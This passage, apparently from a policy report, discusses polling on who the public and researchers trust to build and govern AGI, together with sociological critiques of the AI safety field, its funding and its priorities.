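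The 44% and 15% figures for trust in companies come from different questions, so they do not show that trust fell. Bryson Gillette and Anthropic were also working for organisations with a stake in the answers, although Anthropic published a result that is awkward for itself. Other recent polls also suggest that trust in AI companies is low. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) in March, only 5% of American adults thought that the people leading AI development represented their interests. The share who thought those people did not represent their interests rose from 37% to 47% in a year. The polling firm Verasight found that 9% of Americans saw AI companies' proposals for regulation as genuine attempts to protect the public, while 43% thought the companies had designed them mainly to benefit themselves.

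The public and the researchers differ most about the US military. The public gave it 1.56 out of 3, while researchers working in the United States gave it 0.73. A military AGI project might therefore begin with public support but have trouble hiring. In the same survey, 31% of researchers said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons.

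Trust in governments was also low. In 2018, 26% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in the federal government to manage AI. In Anthropic's survey, 20% trusted it to make decisions about AI, and the same share trusted international bodies. The word "scientific" may explain why international scientific organisations did so much better in the Bryson Gillette poll.

Defenders of expert choice can point out that independent experts came first in Anthropic's survey. But many people who have proposed builders for AGI worked for a possible builder, owned part of one or depended on the same few donors, so the public might not regard them as independent. Trusting experts to advise is also different from letting them decide whether to risk everyone's lives. In the Bryson Gillette poll, people who knew least about what AI can do ranked technology companies first as decision-makers,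 while those who knew most preferred international scientific organisations.

Researchers have not been eager to share the choice. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, says that researchers want the public involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning roughly in how people use AI rather than in what researchers create. Most also thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities, but this did not lead them to want the public to make the choice instead.

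### Who belongs to the field, and the replies to its critics

Sociologists have studied how a fairly small group came to influence this choice. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how AI safety ideas spread through online communities, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. A summary of the research from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, adds that members of the group have taken jobs throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations. Müller and Spielkamp give the example of a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy that placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy.

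Critics also dispute the field's goals. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the term hides disagreements about values and makes a political choice look like a technical one. They want researchers to pursue several specific goals and to let more disciplines and communities help choose them. On this view, asking who should build AGI assumes that it is worth building before that question has been settled.

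Müller and Spielkamp also object to the field's arithmetic. If a writer multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by a practically infinite number of future people, the result outweighs any injustice today. That is a fair criticism of some arguments for putting the distant future first, but fear of extinction doesn't depend on those arguments. A 1% chance of killing eight billion living people means 80 million expected deaths. Critics can still doubt the 1%, and Müller and Spielkamp question how much such estimates mean when nobody has observed a comparable event.

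O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers for the one thing that most worried them about AI, and only 3% named existential risk. They say this corrects the safety field's emphasis on speculative dangers. But even the most common worry, malicious use, accounted for only 11% of answers. Existential risk, alignment, advanced AI, general safety and human disempowerment together accounted for at most 12%. The result is good evidence that most AI researchers don't share the safety field's priorities, but it doesn't show much about how likely they think a catastrophe is, because a person can think extinction possible and still worry more about something else.

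The field has also broadened. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a study of its funding and publications, found that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. Institutes in Britain, Canada, Australia and elsewhere had joined a field that once had one main donor. This partly answers the complaint about a small circle of funders, but taxpayers have no more say than before over which company or country builds AGI.

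Company leaders, by contrast, have gained direct access to governments. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral joined G7 leaders at their June 2026 summit to discuss how to govern AI. The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 experts about the future of AI, and almost 70% expected the leading AI companies to be the most powerful non-state actors by 2035. One of their main fears was that the companies would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them.
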